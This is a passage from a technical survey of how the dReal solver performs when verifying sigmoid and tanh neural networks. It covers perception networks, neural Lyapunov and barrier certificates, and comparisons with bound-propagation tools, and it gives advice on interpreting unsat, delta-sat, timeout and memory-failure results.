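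The property requires the estimate to be within 0.25 meters of the true distance. Serrano and colleagues divided the region with d from −3 to −0.37 meters and yaw from −0.03 to 0.17 radians into a 20 × 20 grid. Each of the 400 cells, about 13 centimeters by 0.01 radians, became a separate query.

In a second experiment, some training images had a gap in the lane marker. The decoder received a third input for this variation. The new perception network had a convolutional layer with 36 tanh outputs, a layer of 32 tanh neurons and one sigmoid output.

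| | Complete lane marker | Marker with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2 | 3 |
| Activations in both networks | 448 | 453 |
| Allowed error | 0.25 m | 0.5 m |
| Cells | 400 | 242 |
| Proved | 218 (55%) | 89 (37%) |
| Violated | 56 (14%) | 88 (36%) |
| Undecided | 126 (32%) | 65 (27%) |

The 400 cells took 208.43 hours on a machine with 24 processor cores and 1 terabyte of memory, with up to five cells running at once. The average is 31 minutes per cell if this figure adds up the times of the separate processes, but could be as high as 2.6 hours if it is elapsed time. Violations took less time to find than proofs. The script tested the center of each cell before calling dReal, so some of the 56 violations may have been found without the solver.

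Even the lower average is 37 times the query time for the car controller with 1,000 neurons, although each cell covers only 1/400 of the region. The two experiments check different properties and may have used different hardware, so this ratio doesn't isolate the effect of depth. But the number of neurons doesn't reliably predict run time, because the perception query took much longer with fewer than half as many activations.

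The undecided cells are the clearest failures. Serrano and colleagues suggest rerunning them with a smaller δ, but don't report the δ they used or a time limit, so it is unclear how many of the 126 cells more computation could have settled.

The second experiment tested a lenient property. It allowed an error of 0.5 meters, although the true distance varied only between −1 and −0.75 meters. A network that always returned −0.875 would be wrong by at most 0.125 meters. The 88 violated cells therefore indicate that the perception network was inaccurate in this region. Another 65 cells were undecided, which reflects the limits of the proof method.

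All these proofs cover only images that the decoder can generate, so an unsat answer does not apply to real camera images that the decoder cannot reproduce. In the first experiment, the decoder's images had an average structural similarity of 0.823 to the originals, where 1 means identical.

### Other dReal runs on network outputs

Few other published experiments use dReal to check a plain input-output property of a sigmoid or tanh network, and none appear to be from 2025 or 2026. Recent dReal experiments more often involve networks that serve as certificates.

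*Neural Abstractions* (2023) replaces the right-hand side of a complicated differential equation ẋ = f(x) with a network N, so that other tools can analyze the system more easily. dReal searches for a state at which N(x) and f(x) differ by more than the allowed error. If no such state exists, N together with its error bound can stand in for f in a safety proof. The query contains only the network's output, but this network is piecewise linear. dReal is needed because f may contain exponentials or trigonometric functions.

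*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) extends the approach to sigmoid networks. Checking such a network's error with dReal would take a plain output query with one input per state variable. dReal is promising for this if the system has few state variables, because it can handle f and the sigmoids in the same formula.

Some newer tools keep the design of an SMT solver but adapt it to neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists NeuralSAT, which combines the logical search of an SMT solver with a component that uses approximations of the network to rule out cases. dReal has no such component and treats a network like any other formula.

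### Nine inputs with other solvers

A 2023 experiment with electric-motor data gives a rough idea of the network sizes that general SMT solvers can handle, although it did not include dReal. The researchers trained 15 networks, one for each combination of five architectures and three activation functions (ReLU, sigmoid and tanh). Each network takes nine inputs, including voltages, currents, temperatures and the motor speed, and outputs two temperatures and the torque.

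The queries tested local robustness. Each input could change by up to ε = 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and each output was allowed to change by up to τ = 0.1 or 1. There were 30 queries for each activation function, each with a one-hour limit. Of the four solvers in the experiment, only cvc5 and MathSAT accept exponentials.

cvc5 solved none of the 60 sigmoid and tanh queries. MathSAT solved seven, all of them for sigmoid networks and with τ = 1. The table shows its times in seconds for these queries.

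| Hidden neurons | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 32 | 1,475 | not solved | not solved |
| 64 | not solved | not solved | not solved |
| 16 and 8 | 209 | 54 | 796 |
| 32 and 16 | not solved | not solved | not solved |

MathSAT therefore solved the queries for all three sizes of input change only on the two smallest architectures, and only with the larger output tolerance. That tolerance of 1 is very generous because it is at least half the range of the data, which the researchers had scaled to a width of 1 or 2, depending on the activation function. On the ReLU networks, both MathSAT and cvc5 solved 29 of the 30 queries. So the networks were small enough for these solvers, and the exponentials caused most of the difficulty.

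The 30 tanh failures may be partly due to how the formula was written. The files defined tanh by the textbook quotient, in which the input appears more than once, but wrote the sigmoid in a form where the input appears only once. The results therefore do not show that tanh networks are inherently harder.

They are also not enough to predict dReal's performance on the same queries. For τ = 0.1, all 15 ReLU queries had solutions, so many of the corresponding sigmoid and tanh queries may have solutions too. For queries with solutions, an exact solver must prove that a solution exists, whereas dReal can stop with delta-sat, so dReal might finish some queries on which MathSAT timed out. For queries without solutions, dReal would have to cover a nine-dimensional box, whereas the published dReal experiments on the car and the lane marker involved only two or three dimensions.

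## Sizes reached when the network's derivative enters the formula

Early networks whose derivatives entered a dReal query were very small. The pendulum certificate in Neural Lyapunov Control (Chang et al., 2019) has one hidden layer of six neurons. Wei and colleagues list it with two later works that used dReal and two-layer networks, and they remark that researchers have chosen networks largely to suit their verification method. When they tried Neural Lyapunov Control on their own test systems, training did not converge within a reasonable time for systems with four or more state variables.

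In recent experiments by Liu (2026), Vertovec and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues, dReal proved derivative conditions for tanh certificates with one hidden layer of 128 neurons or two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, all for systems with at most three state variables. Liu's paper, *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, developed two of the newest proofs with an experimental version of LyZNet, a Python tool presented in 2024 that trains and verifies neural Lyapunov functions.

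### The systems and the results

Vertovec and colleagues trained barrier certificates for six systems and ran dReal on four of them:

- Barrier 2 follows ẋ1 = e^(−x1) + x2 − 1 and ẋ2 = −sin²(x1) and must avoid a disk.
- Barrier 3 has polynomial dynamics and must avoid a disk and an L-shaped obstacle.
- Barrier 4 is a drone with two position coordinates and a heading, which must avoid a round obstacle.
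- Darboux is a second polynomial system, for which they used a large network to obtain a large safe region.

A proof had to cover the unsafe states as well as the derivative condition.

Wei and colleagues trained Lyapunov functions together with controllers for systems under disturbances such as wind or friction. Their derivative condition contains the worst disturbance instead of a variable for it. If the disturbance d enters the dynamics through a matrix G and its length is at most ε(x), it can raise V̇ by at most ‖∇V·G‖·ε(x). The condition is therefore

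∇V·f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V·G‖·ε(x) + ω(x) ≤ 0

where ω is a small safety margin. This saves a dimension of the search box for each component of the disturbance, but adds a norm to the formula. The condition must hold at all states outside a small ball and inside the level set V ≤ V_r, so the formula contains V, its gradient and the controller. The controller is itself a network, whose output the formula clips to the permitted commands. For the quadrotor and the robot arm it has 32 ReLU neurons.

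Liu uses the Lyapunov function V_p(x)·e^(G(x)). The factor V_p, called the anchor, has 48 tanh neurons and determines the function's behavior near the equilibrium. G is a network with two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons, shifted so that G(0) = 0. One of the two verified systems describes the swings of two coupled electrical machines. The other system's lowest-order terms are cubic, and its cubic part has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

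The table lists dReal's results on the derivative conditions. The first four rows are the barrier certificates, the next rows are the Lyapunov functions for systems with disturbances, and the last two are the anchored networks.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | δ | Time limit | Computer | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | not given | not given | Core i7, 16 GB | proved, 635 s |
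| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | not given | not given | Core i7, 16 GB | proved, 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | 64, 64 | not given | not given | Core i7, 16 GB | timeout |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | not given | not given | Core i7, 16 GB | timeout |
| Pendulum | 2 | 128 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 h | Core i9, 64 GB | 2 of 4 trials, about 989 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | two or three of 128 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 h | Core i9, 64 GB | timeout |
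| Unicycle | 2 | 128 | 10⁻⁶ | not reached | Core i9, 64 GB | proved, 3.8 s |
| Unicycle | 2 | two or three of 128 | 10⁻⁶ | not reached | Core i9, 64 GB | out of memory |
| Third-order system | 3 | 128 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 h | Core i9, 64 GB | 1 of 4 trials, about 107 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | two or three of 128 | 10⁻⁶ | not reached | Core i9, 64 GB | out of memory |
| Cart-pole | 4 | one, two or three of 128 | 10⁻⁶ | 4 h | Core i9, 64 GB | timeout |
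| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 128 | 10⁻⁶ | 6 h | Core i9, 64 GB | timeout |
| Robot arm | 8 | 128 | 10⁻⁶ | 12 h | Core i9, 64 GB | timeout |
| Two machines | 2 | anchor 48; network 32, 32 | not given | not given | 48 parallel jobs | proved, 1,045 s |
| Cubic system | 2 | anchor 48; network 32, 32 | not given | not given | not given | proved, 346 s |

The four trials for each Lyapunov entry use networks trained from different random seeds. The averages of 989 seconds for the pendulum and 107 seconds for the third-order system appear to cover only the runs that finished. Counting each timeout as one hour raises them to at least 2,295 and 2,727 seconds, respectively.

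The two timeouts on barrier certificates are harder to interpret without knowing the time limit, but dReal's running time on Barrier 4 can be roughly estimated. Vertovec and colleagues' verifier divides the state space into regions and needed 1,432 of them for Barrier 2 and 3,554 for Barrier 3. Dividing dReal's times on those barriers by these counts gives 0.44 and 0.51 seconds per region. Barrier 4 needed 25,446 regions with a network of the same size, so at this rate dReal would take between three and four hours. This is only a guess, because it rests on two data points and Barrier 4 has one more state variable.

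### More layers and wider layers

Wei and colleagues varied the number of hidden layers while keeping the system and the width fixed, so their results are the best evidence on depth. They also checked two conditions on V that contain no derivative. Positivity requires V > 0 outside a small ball around the equilibrium, and inclusion requires a small ball to lie inside the level set V ≤ V_r. The pendulum and the unicycle needed no inclusion query, because a bound on the slope of V had already settled the question.

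| System | State variables | Hidden layers of 128 | Positivity | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 0.06 s | not needed |
| | | 2 | 55 s | not needed |
| | | 3 | over 1 h | not needed |
| Unicycle | 2 | 1 | 0.10 s | not needed |
| | | 2 | 40 s | not needed |
| | | 3 | over 1 h | not needed |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1 | 33 s | 0.04 s |
| | | 2 | over 1 h | 20 s |
| | | 3 | over 1 h | over 1 h |
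| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 | over 1 h | 0.17 s |
| | | 2 | over 1 h | 501 s |
| | | 3 | over 1 h | out of memory |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 1 | over 1 h | over 1 h |
| Robot arm | 8 | 1 | over 1 h | over 1 h |

In the four cases where dReal finished with both one and two hidden layers, the second layer made the query about 400 to 3,000 times slower. A third layer either made it at least another 65 times slower or exhausted the memory.

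Much of this slowdown could come from the extra arithmetic. With two inputs, evaluating a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons takes 384 multiplications by weights. Adding a second layer of the same size raises this to 16,768, or to 49,280 if the solver evaluates the first layer again for each neuron of the second. If the time per box grows in proportion, each box takes 44 to 128 times as long. The pendulum's positivity query became about 920 times slower, so dReal would have needed only about 7 to 21 times as many boxes. Sharing subexpressions can reduce the arithmetic but not the number of boxes.

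(The layers in this study have a second weight matrix after the activation. A script can multiply it into the next layer's weights, and the counts above assume that it does.)

Keeping to one hidden layer because of dReal would have reduced the verified region only slightly on these systems. With three hidden layers instead of one, the region grew from 71.9 to 75.2 percent of the state space on the pendulum, from 62.1 to 63.9 percent on the unicycle, from 39.8 to 41.9 percent on the third-order system and from 5.36 to 5.43 percent on the cart-pole. A barrier certificate around irregular obstacles may need more layers, but these results don't cover that case.

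No experiment varied the width alone. Every derivative proof with two hidden layers used widths of 64 or less, and every attempt with two layers of 128 failed, even though the wider networks ran on a newer processor with four times the memory. Doubling the width from 64 to 128 quadruples the number of weights between the two hidden layers. If a script writes the gradient out in full, the number of tanh terms in one partial derivative also rises about fourfold, from 8,256 to 32,896. Width therefore plausibly has an effect, but the queries also differed in their dynamics, their controllers and possibly δ, so the data do not show that a width of 128 caused the failures.

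dReal checked the unicycle's derivative condition in under four seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The steering controller was wider, at 1,000 neurons, but its derivative did not enter the formula. No one has tested how wide a single-layer certificate can become before dReal fails.

### More state variables

The positivity column also shows the effect of the number of state variables. The unicycle has two and the cart-pole has four, but both have the same network width, limit on the slope of V and excluded ball (radius 0.05). With one hidden layer, dReal took 0.10 seconds for the unicycle and more than an hour for the cart-pole. The cart-pole therefore took at least 36,000 times as long, or about 190 times as long for each additional variable.

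Part of this difference comes from the certificates. On the unicycle, the verified level set reaches V = 0.32. On the cart-pole, V_r must be below 0.05, since otherwise the slope bound would have settled the inclusion condition without a query. dReal can discard a box only if its bounds on V are tight enough to exclude zero. The cart-pole's lower values therefore require narrower boxes, and its state space has more dimensions.

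The inclusion query on the same cart-pole network took 0.17 seconds with one hidden layer. This query also has four state variables, but it covers only a box with sides of 0.1, whose volume is about 1/89,000 of the state space. So dReal can handle four state variables if the region is small enough. The quadrotor's inclusion query, which has six variables, ran for more than an hour, even though its region was also much smaller than the state space.

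A calculation by Wei and colleagues explains why the number of variables matters so much, and why better bounds help. Suppose a verifier knows only how steep a function can be. If the slope is at most K, the verifier's error on a box grows like K·r, where r is the distance from the box's center to its corners. If it also computes the gradient at the center and has a limit H on the second derivatives, the error grows like H·r². For n state variables and a required accuracy e, the worst-case number of boxes is then proportional to

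- (1/e)ⁿ with slopes only
- (1/e)^(n/2) with gradients and second derivatives

For an accuracy of 0.01 and K = H = 1, the first verifier needs boxes of size 0.01 and the second boxes of size 0.1. Ignoring constant factors, the first needs 100 times as many boxes for two state variables, 10,000 times as many for four and 100 million times as many for eight. Wei and colleagues group dReal with the first verifier, though pruning can keep its box count well below this worst case.

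Better bounds make larger systems feasible to verify, but run times still grow sharply. The region-based verifier of Vertovec and colleagues also handled a cart-pole, using a network with widths of 64 and 64, as in Barriers 2 and 3. This took 3.0 million regions and 36 minutes, while the two-variable systems needed only a few thousand regions and finished in seconds. The algorithm by Wei and colleagues took 0.7 seconds to check the derivative condition for the pendulum and 9.5 hours for the robot arm, both with one hidden layer and on a graphics processor (GPU).

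Liu also trained a certificate for a system with ten state variables, using 64 anchor neurons and three hidden layers of 256. He tested its derivative condition on about a million sampled states and found no violation within the level set, which contained half of the samples. He calls the result numerical evidence rather than a formal certificate, and says that such systems remain challenging for both dReal and current neural network verifiers.

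### What the derivative adds to the difficulty

With one hidden layer, the unicycle's positivity condition took 0.10 seconds to check and its derivative condition took 3.8 seconds, 38 times as long. For the pendulum, the times were 0.06 seconds and about 989 seconds, over 16,000 times as long, and half of the trials did not finish. The gradient does not cause the whole increase, because the dynamics, the controller and the disturbance enter the formula with it.

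Differences in the controller and the region may explain the contrast between the two systems. The pendulum's state space has more than nine times the area of the unicycle's. Its controller is also allowed to change its command up to 38 times as fast as the state changes, compared with 3 times for the unicycle's. When dReal bounds the command over a box, a steeper controller gives a wider interval, and the formula multiplies this interval by part of the gradient. Both differences would make the pendulum harder for dReal, but Wei and colleagues did not test how much each contributes.

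dReal finished Barrier 2, whose dynamics contain an exponential and a squared sine, in about a third of the time it took for the polynomial Barrier 3, so the more complicated dynamics were not slower here. A few extra functions in f add little arithmetic compared with 128 tanh neurons and their derivatives. The shape of the certificate and the obstacles probably affects the solving time more.

On the unicycle, dReal ran out of memory on the derivative condition with two hidden layers, but only ran out of time on the positivity condition with three. The positivity formula has more tanh terms in either encoding (with substitution, about 2.1 million against roughly 100,000), so formula length alone cannot explain the memory failures. The derivative formula has more products of uncertain quantities, since it multiplies slopes from successive layers and then multiplies the result by the dynamics.

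A certificate's form can make its derivative condition easier to check by allowing the part that vanishes to be divided out. For example, the system ẋ = −x³ with V = x² has V̇ = −2x⁴, which is only −0.0002 at x = 0.1. dReal's default δ of 0.001 relaxes the query V̇ ≥ 0 enough for that point to satisfy it, so delta-sat is a correct answer even though the system is stable.

Liu avoids this by checking V̇ divided by V and by a power of the distance from the equilibrium. Both divisors are positive away from the equilibrium, so the sign doesn't change. In the example, V̇/V = −2x², and dividing by x² gives −2 at every state, so the condition has the same margin near the equilibrium as far from it. In general, the power depends on the lowest-order terms of the dynamics. It is 0 if they are linear and 2 if they are cubic.

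Division by V also shortens the formula. Because Liu's certificate is V = V_p·e^G, its logarithm is log V_p + G, and

V̇/V = (∇ log V_p + ∇G)·f

The exponential of the two-layer network and the final tanh that keeps the certificate below 1 drop out, and the gradients of the anchor and the network are added. Only the condition that restricts the search to a level set still uses the value of V.

Liu replaces the search with a calculation in a small ball around the equilibrium. The lowest-order dynamics dominate there, and explicit bounds on the remaining terms and on ∇G show that they cannot reverse the sign. dReal then checks the region outside the ball and the boundary of the domain. Together these steps prove convergence to the equilibrium itself, which a proof that excludes the ball does not. The user must also verify the anchor for the lowest-order dynamics, but only on a sphere around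 the equilibrium, because both the anchor and those dynamics scale in a known way with distance.

**Several certificates in one query.** Huang and colleagues use dReal for systems that switch between modes, where each mode i has its own dynamics f_i and its own neural Lyapunov function V_i. Their query looks for a state outside a small ball at which at least one of these violations occurs:

- V_i ≤ 0 for some mode i
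- V̇_i ≥ 0 for some mode i
- V_j ≥ V_i at a state where the system may switch from mode i to mode j

With three modes and six permitted switches, the formula has twelve alternatives, of which only three contain derivatives. The six alternatives for switches each compare two networks, so each contains twice as many neurons as a positivity condition. Submitting the alternatives as separate queries keeps the derivative of one network out of queries about another, and lets dReal return results for the other modes when one is difficult.

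Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on a machine with an RTX 3090 graphics processor, which can speed up training but not the proof, because dReal runs only on CPUs.

### Bound propagation on the same networks

The bound propagation method of Vertovec and colleagues represents each bound as a linear function of the state. For a derivative condition, it must also bound the slopes of the activation functions and then multiply these bounds, as the chain rule requires.

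Suppose that a and b are two factors in such a product, with lower limits a_l and b_l. Then (a − a_l)·(b − b_l) cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

a·b ≥ a_l·b + b_l·a − a_l·b_l

The right-hand side is linear in a and b, so linear bounds on a and b in terms of the state also give a linear bound on the product. Vertovec and colleagues apply this step, known as a McCormick relaxation, layer by layer and then to the product of the gradient and the dynamics. Where the bounds are too loose, their program splits the region along its longest edge and tries again.

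Linear bounds let terms that share a state variable cancel, as in the two-neuron network. They also improve quickly as regions shrink, like the second-derivative bounds in the calculation above. Halving a region's width reduces the gap between a smooth curve and a suitable straight line to about a quarter, but usually only halves the error of plain interval arithmetic.

On the two barrier certificates that dReal proved in 635 and 1,820 seconds, bound propagation took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. It also proved Barrier 4 in 25 seconds and the large Darboux network in 145 seconds on a GTX 1060, an older consumer graphics processor. For two further systems, in which the certificate condition allows a choice of command, Vertovec and colleagues list dReal's result as "N/A", which does not indicate a failed dReal run. Encoding the choice at the corners of the command range would have taken only two copies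 of the inequality for their cart-pole and four for the other system.

α,β-CROWN is a widely used verifier that combines bound propagation with splitting and runs on GPUs. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues it proved every positivity condition in at most 14 seconds, including those for the quadrotor and the robot arm. Its time for the pendulum rose only from 0.9 to 1.7 seconds as the number of hidden layers went from one to three. For the easiest queries dReal was faster, with 0.06 seconds against 0.93 on the pendulum's one-layer positivity condition and 0.17 against 0.42 on the cart-pole's inclusion condition.

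α,β-CROWN did much worse on the derivative condition. It succeeded only on the pendulum, in 4.4, 6.7 and 8.8 seconds for one, two and three hidden layers. On the unicycle, the third-order system, the cart-pole and the quadrotor, its bounds became "not a number", and on the robot arm it stopped with an internal error. These failures look like numerical or software problems, because they already occur on the unicycle with two state variables and one hidden layer. dReal proved the condition in that case in 3.8 seconds, so it can still be useful where a faster tool fails.

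The comparison slightly favored α,β-CROWN in one respect. The tool accepts only linear constraints on the inputs, so Wei and colleagues replaced the round balls in its queries with boxes and chose box sizes that made the queries easier.

The algorithm that Wei and colleagues propose was the only one to prove all the conditions. On an ordinary processor, it still proved the pendulum's derivative condition in under a second for each depth, and failed only on the robot arm's derivative condition, with a 12-hour limit. Its advantage over dReal therefore does not come mainly from the GPU. The algorithm depends on networks trained with limits on their overall slope, which it uses to bound second and third derivatives, while dReal accepts networks without such limits.

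A success from this algorithm can also be weaker than unsat from dReal. The algorithm stops with success once its upper and lower bounds on the minimum differ by at most δ and it has found no violation. This proves the condition only to within δ. For the cart-pole, δ is 10⁻⁶, which is larger than the required margin ω of 5·10⁻⁷ at the edge of the excluded ball, so such a success would not quite prove that V decreases there. If the lower bound reaches zero, the proof has no such gap.

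Two of the three comparisons with dReal come from researchers presenting a competing verifier. Vertovec and colleagues used identically trained networks for both methods, and Wei and colleagues used the same precision, which removes some sources of bias. But dReal's speed also depends on how the script writes tanh, whether hidden neurons are variables, and how many processor cores dReal may use. Their descriptions of the experiments do not cover these choices, so dReal might run faster with a carefully written query. It would have to run more than 300 times faster to match bound propagation on Barriers 2 and 3.

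Liu had less reason to favor either verifier, since his contribution is a network architecture and he supplies verification code for both. On the two-machine system, dReal took 1,045 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds on an H100, a data-center GPU, which is a factor of 51. On the cubic system, the times were 346 and 53 seconds, a factor of 6.5. dReal used 48 parallel jobs for the two-machine run. If all of them were busy throughout, a single core would have needed almost 14 hours.

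## Reading timeouts, memory failures and delta-sat answers

A dReal run on a network can end in unsat, delta-sat, a timeout or a memory failure. Only unsat proves the property, and even then the user should check that the query file describes the intended problem.

| Outcome | What it establishes | First step |
|---|---|---|
| unsat | The formula in the file has no solution | Check that the file describes the intended network and inputs |
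| delta-sat | The relaxed formula has a solution | Evaluate the network at the returned point |
| Timeout | Nothing | Search numerically for a violation |
| Out of memory | Nothing | Measure the size of the formula |

### After unsat

dReal also returns unsat when a mistake in the script has left the formula without solutions. If a script swaps the limits of x1 in the two-neuron file and asserts x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ −1, every property passes. To detect this, delete the output condition and run the rest of the file. The answer should then be delta-sat.

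Bounds that are too narrow but not contradictory pass this test. Suppose the script drops the minus sign from the lower limit of x1, so the file asserts 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1. Only x1 = 1 remains, where y is at most 0.964, and dReal correctly returns unsat for y ≥ 1.6. Checking a property known to be false exposes the mistake. In the intended box y reaches 1.523, so the query y ≥ 1.5 must return delta-sat, but dReal returns unsat for the faulty file. For a larger network, the script can evaluate a few thousand random inputs and set the threshold just below the highest output it finds.

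Wrong bounds on hidden variables have the same effect. If the script gives h1 and h2 the sigmoid's limits, 0 and 1, then h1 − h2 cannot exceed 0.964 either. In a deep network, such a mistake may exclude only some inputs. A more thorough test is to fix the inputs at a sampled point and omit the output condition. If dReal returns unsat, some bound excludes a value that the network takes at that point.

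A sign error inside the network can pass the threshold tests. If the file computes h1 + h2 instead of h1 − h2, the maximum is still 1.523, now at (1, 0), so the thresholds 1.6 and 1.5 still give the expected answers. The two networks also agree at x1 = x2 = 0.5, where h2 is 0, but at (0, 1) the intended network returns 1.523 and the faulty one returns 0. Test points should therefore be random rather than round numbers.

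For a Lyapunov query, the user can reverse the sign of the controller. In the one-variable example, u = +2·tanh(x) drives the state away from the origin and makes V̇ positive everywhere outside the excluded ball, so the query must return delta-sat.

The proof checker for older versions of dReal can confirm some unsat answers. On the example in dReal's documentation, it solved four subproblems and finished within three seconds. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (2014) reports that it could not confirm every unsat answer. The obstacle was basic facts about nonlinear functions that are easy to establish with numerical algorithms but not with symbolic ones. dReal4 lists no proof option, but a second run with the other encoding is a partial substitute, because it can expose errors in the script, though not a solver error that affects both runs.

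### After delta-sat

After a run with `--model`, the script should take the midpoints of the printed input intervals, ignore any hidden variables, and evaluate the original trained network there. A short gradient search from that point, restricted to the allowed inputs, then looks for a worse output nearby. There are three possible results:

- The network violates the property by more than the rounding error of the evaluation. The property is false, and the point is a counterexample.
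- The property holds at the point, but by no more than the formula's slack. This is δ in the substituted encoding, and more if hidden neurons have their own equations. A smaller δ may settle the question.
- The property holds at the point by clearly more than the slack. The file probably describes a different network, and the tests for unsat answers apply here too.

In the substituted encoding, the two-neuron query y ≥ 1.53 has a relaxed threshold of 1.52 at δ = 0.01. Points near (0, 1) reach this threshold, so dReal may return delta-sat. The network's output at these points is at most 1.523, and the gradient search finds nothing higher, so the property appears to hold with a margin of about 0.0068. At δ = 0.001 the relaxed threshold is 1.529, which no input reaches, so dReal must return unsat.

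The margin also determines how small δ has to be. Here, any δ below 0.0068 is small enough. With variables for h1 and h2, the slack is 3δ, so δ must be below about 0.0022. Choosing δ this way avoids rerunning the query with ever smaller values.

**Effect of a smaller δ.** If the property holds by more than the slack, most of the work is in completing the proof. A search that uses only interval evaluation and halves only x1 must discard 26 boxes for y ≥ 1.53, compared with 8 for y ≥ 1.6. The count of 26 is the same at δ = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, because the search discards each box when its upper bound falls below 1.53, regardless of δ. At δ = 0.01 the search may be shorter, but only because it can stop early with delta-sat.

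The query can take much more computation if the output comes very close to the threshold or touches it. Wei and colleagues derived a worst-case limit on the number of boxes for bounds based only on slopes. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies that limit by 100 for two inputs and by a million for six. dReal's search differs, so these factors are only a warning that its work could also grow sharply.

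Serrano and colleagues note that repeatedly reducing δ may never resolve a delta-sat answer. If the property is y ≤ c and c is exactly the maximum of y, the relaxed formula has a solution at every δ. The practical alternative is then to prove a slightly weaker property, with a threshold just above c.

### After a timeout

dReal's option list contains no time limit for a run. Its only time option, `--nlopt-maxtime`, applies to a numerical optimizer. The user must therefore set the limit from outside. On Linux, `timeout 3600 dreal net.smt2` stops the process after an hour and returns exit code 124. A script should record this as a separate outcome. If it treats every output without the word "delta-sat" as a proof, it will count timeouts as proofs.

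A useful first step, before changing the query, is a gradient search from many random inputs, since finding a violation makes the proof attempt pointless. The next is to rerun the query with a threshold the output clearly can't reach. A weighted sum of tanh neurons can't exceed its bias plus the sum of its absolute output weights, so for any threshold clearly above that bound, interval evaluation discards the whole box at once. In the two-neuron network, y ≥ 2.1 is such a query. If this run is slow, the formula is too large or too slow to evaluate. If it finishes quickly, the search is causing the delay, and testing thresholds between this one and the original shows how the time depends on the margin.

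A script can divide the input box into cells and submit each as its own query, so that a timeout loses the result for one cell instead of the whole run. This does not by itself reduce the total work, because dReal would split the box anyway. If hidden neurons are also variables, submitting cells separately forces the first splits onto the inputs rather than those neurons. The `--jobs` option uses several processor cores for one query but does not preserve partial results.

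Serrano and colleagues got a definite result for 274 of their 400 cells. Because 56 of these contained violations, a single query over the whole region could at best have returned delta-sat.

A uniform grid becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Dividing each input's range into twenty parts gives 400 cells for two inputs and 64 million for six. A better approach is to start with a few large cells and split only those that time out. Vertovec and colleagues observed in their own verifier that regions need to be smallest where the certificate or its derivative condition is close to zero, and can be large elsewhere. Neighboring cells should use exactly the same decimal number for their shared edge, since different rounding could leave a gap that no query covers.

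Splitting a disjunction into separate queries means dReal can still prove some conditions when it times out on a harder one. On the third-order system with one hidden layer, dReal proved positivity and inclusion but timed out on the derivative condition for three of the four networks. A combined query would probably have timed out on those three networks, with nothing proved.

Separate queries can also go to different tools. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) used dReal for a quadratic Lyapunov function and α,β-CROWN for a neural one.

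Asserting bounds on the hidden variables, computed by bound propagation, gives dReal a smaller starting box. The script should recompute these bounds for each cell because they tighten as the cell shrinks. No published dReal experiment appears to measure the gain, so it's worth timing a few cells with and without the bounds.

Changing dReal's options may help with slow queries, since Tuncali and colleagues blamed its heuristics for their slow cases. dReal4 offers `--polytope`, `--worklist-fixpoint` and `--random-seed`. The documentation doesn't specify what the random seed affects, and changing it may have no effect on a query without alternatives. Zufferey's 2016 slides on an older version also list two options for the branching heuristic, `--gradbranch` and `--scoring-icp`, which dReal4 no longer lists. A script can run several settings in parallel and accept the first unsat, since every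 unsat answer is exact.

**Retraining for a larger margin.** Wei and colleagues add a margin to the loss terms for positivity, for the derivative condition and for the values of V at the edge of the state space. The loss then penalizes a sampled state until it satisfies these conditions by that margin. They recommend starting with large margins and reducing them gradually. After each pass through the data, they recheck the samples with zero margins and save the network only if no sample violates a condition.

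They also used their own verifier to test limits on the steepness of V. Raising the limit from 1 to 4 increased the time to check the cart-pole's derivative condition from 83 to 147 seconds on an ordinary processor, but made little difference for the pendulum and the unicycle. They warn that a very low limit doesn't really help, because it shrinks the values of V along with the errors of the bounds, so a fixed δ becomes coarser relative to V. dReal's unsat answers stay exact at any scale, but small values of V make an inconclusive delta-sat answer more likely.

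A new certificate can replace the old one, but retraining a controller or a perception network produces a different network, and a proof about the retrained network does not apply to the original.

**Using a smaller network.** Removing a hidden layer is the change with the best published support, because a second layer made dReal hundreds to thousands of times slower on the queries that finished. The evidence on width is weaker. Tuncali and colleagues varied only the width of their steering controller, and the query for the derivative condition took less time with 1,000 neurons than with 300. That condition contains the derivative of a quadratic certificate, not of the network, so the result is weak evidence of how width affects neural certificates.

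α,β-CROWN, a bound-propagation alternative to dReal, accepts sigmoid, tanh, sine, cosine and multiplication, according to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026). It takes a time limit as an input and returns "unknown" when it reaches the limit. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the verifier processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU.

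The query needs some rewriting. α,β-CROWN proves that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, so the user supplies the property itself instead of its negation. For the two-neuron network, F = 1.6 − y. A Lyapunov condition that applies only where V ≤ β becomes

max(V − β, −V̇) > 0

which holds at a state if V is above β or V̇ is negative. The maximum of a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a), so it needs only supported operations.

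An excluded ball of radius r also has to become a box. This box must lie inside the ball for the proof to cover at least as much as the dReal query, so its half-width is at most r/√n for n state variables. The rest of the domain divides into 2n boxes. For two variables and r = 0.1, the half-width is at most 0.0707 and four boxes cover the rest.

Switching tools has produced the largest measured gains of any remedy, but it can also fail. α,β-CROWN failed on the derivative conditions of five of the six systems that Wei and colleagues tested.

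### After a memory failure

The option list has no memory limit either. On Linux, `ulimit -v` sets one for processes started from the same shell, so one large query does not crash others on the same machine. The script should record memory failures separately from timeouts because the remedies differ.

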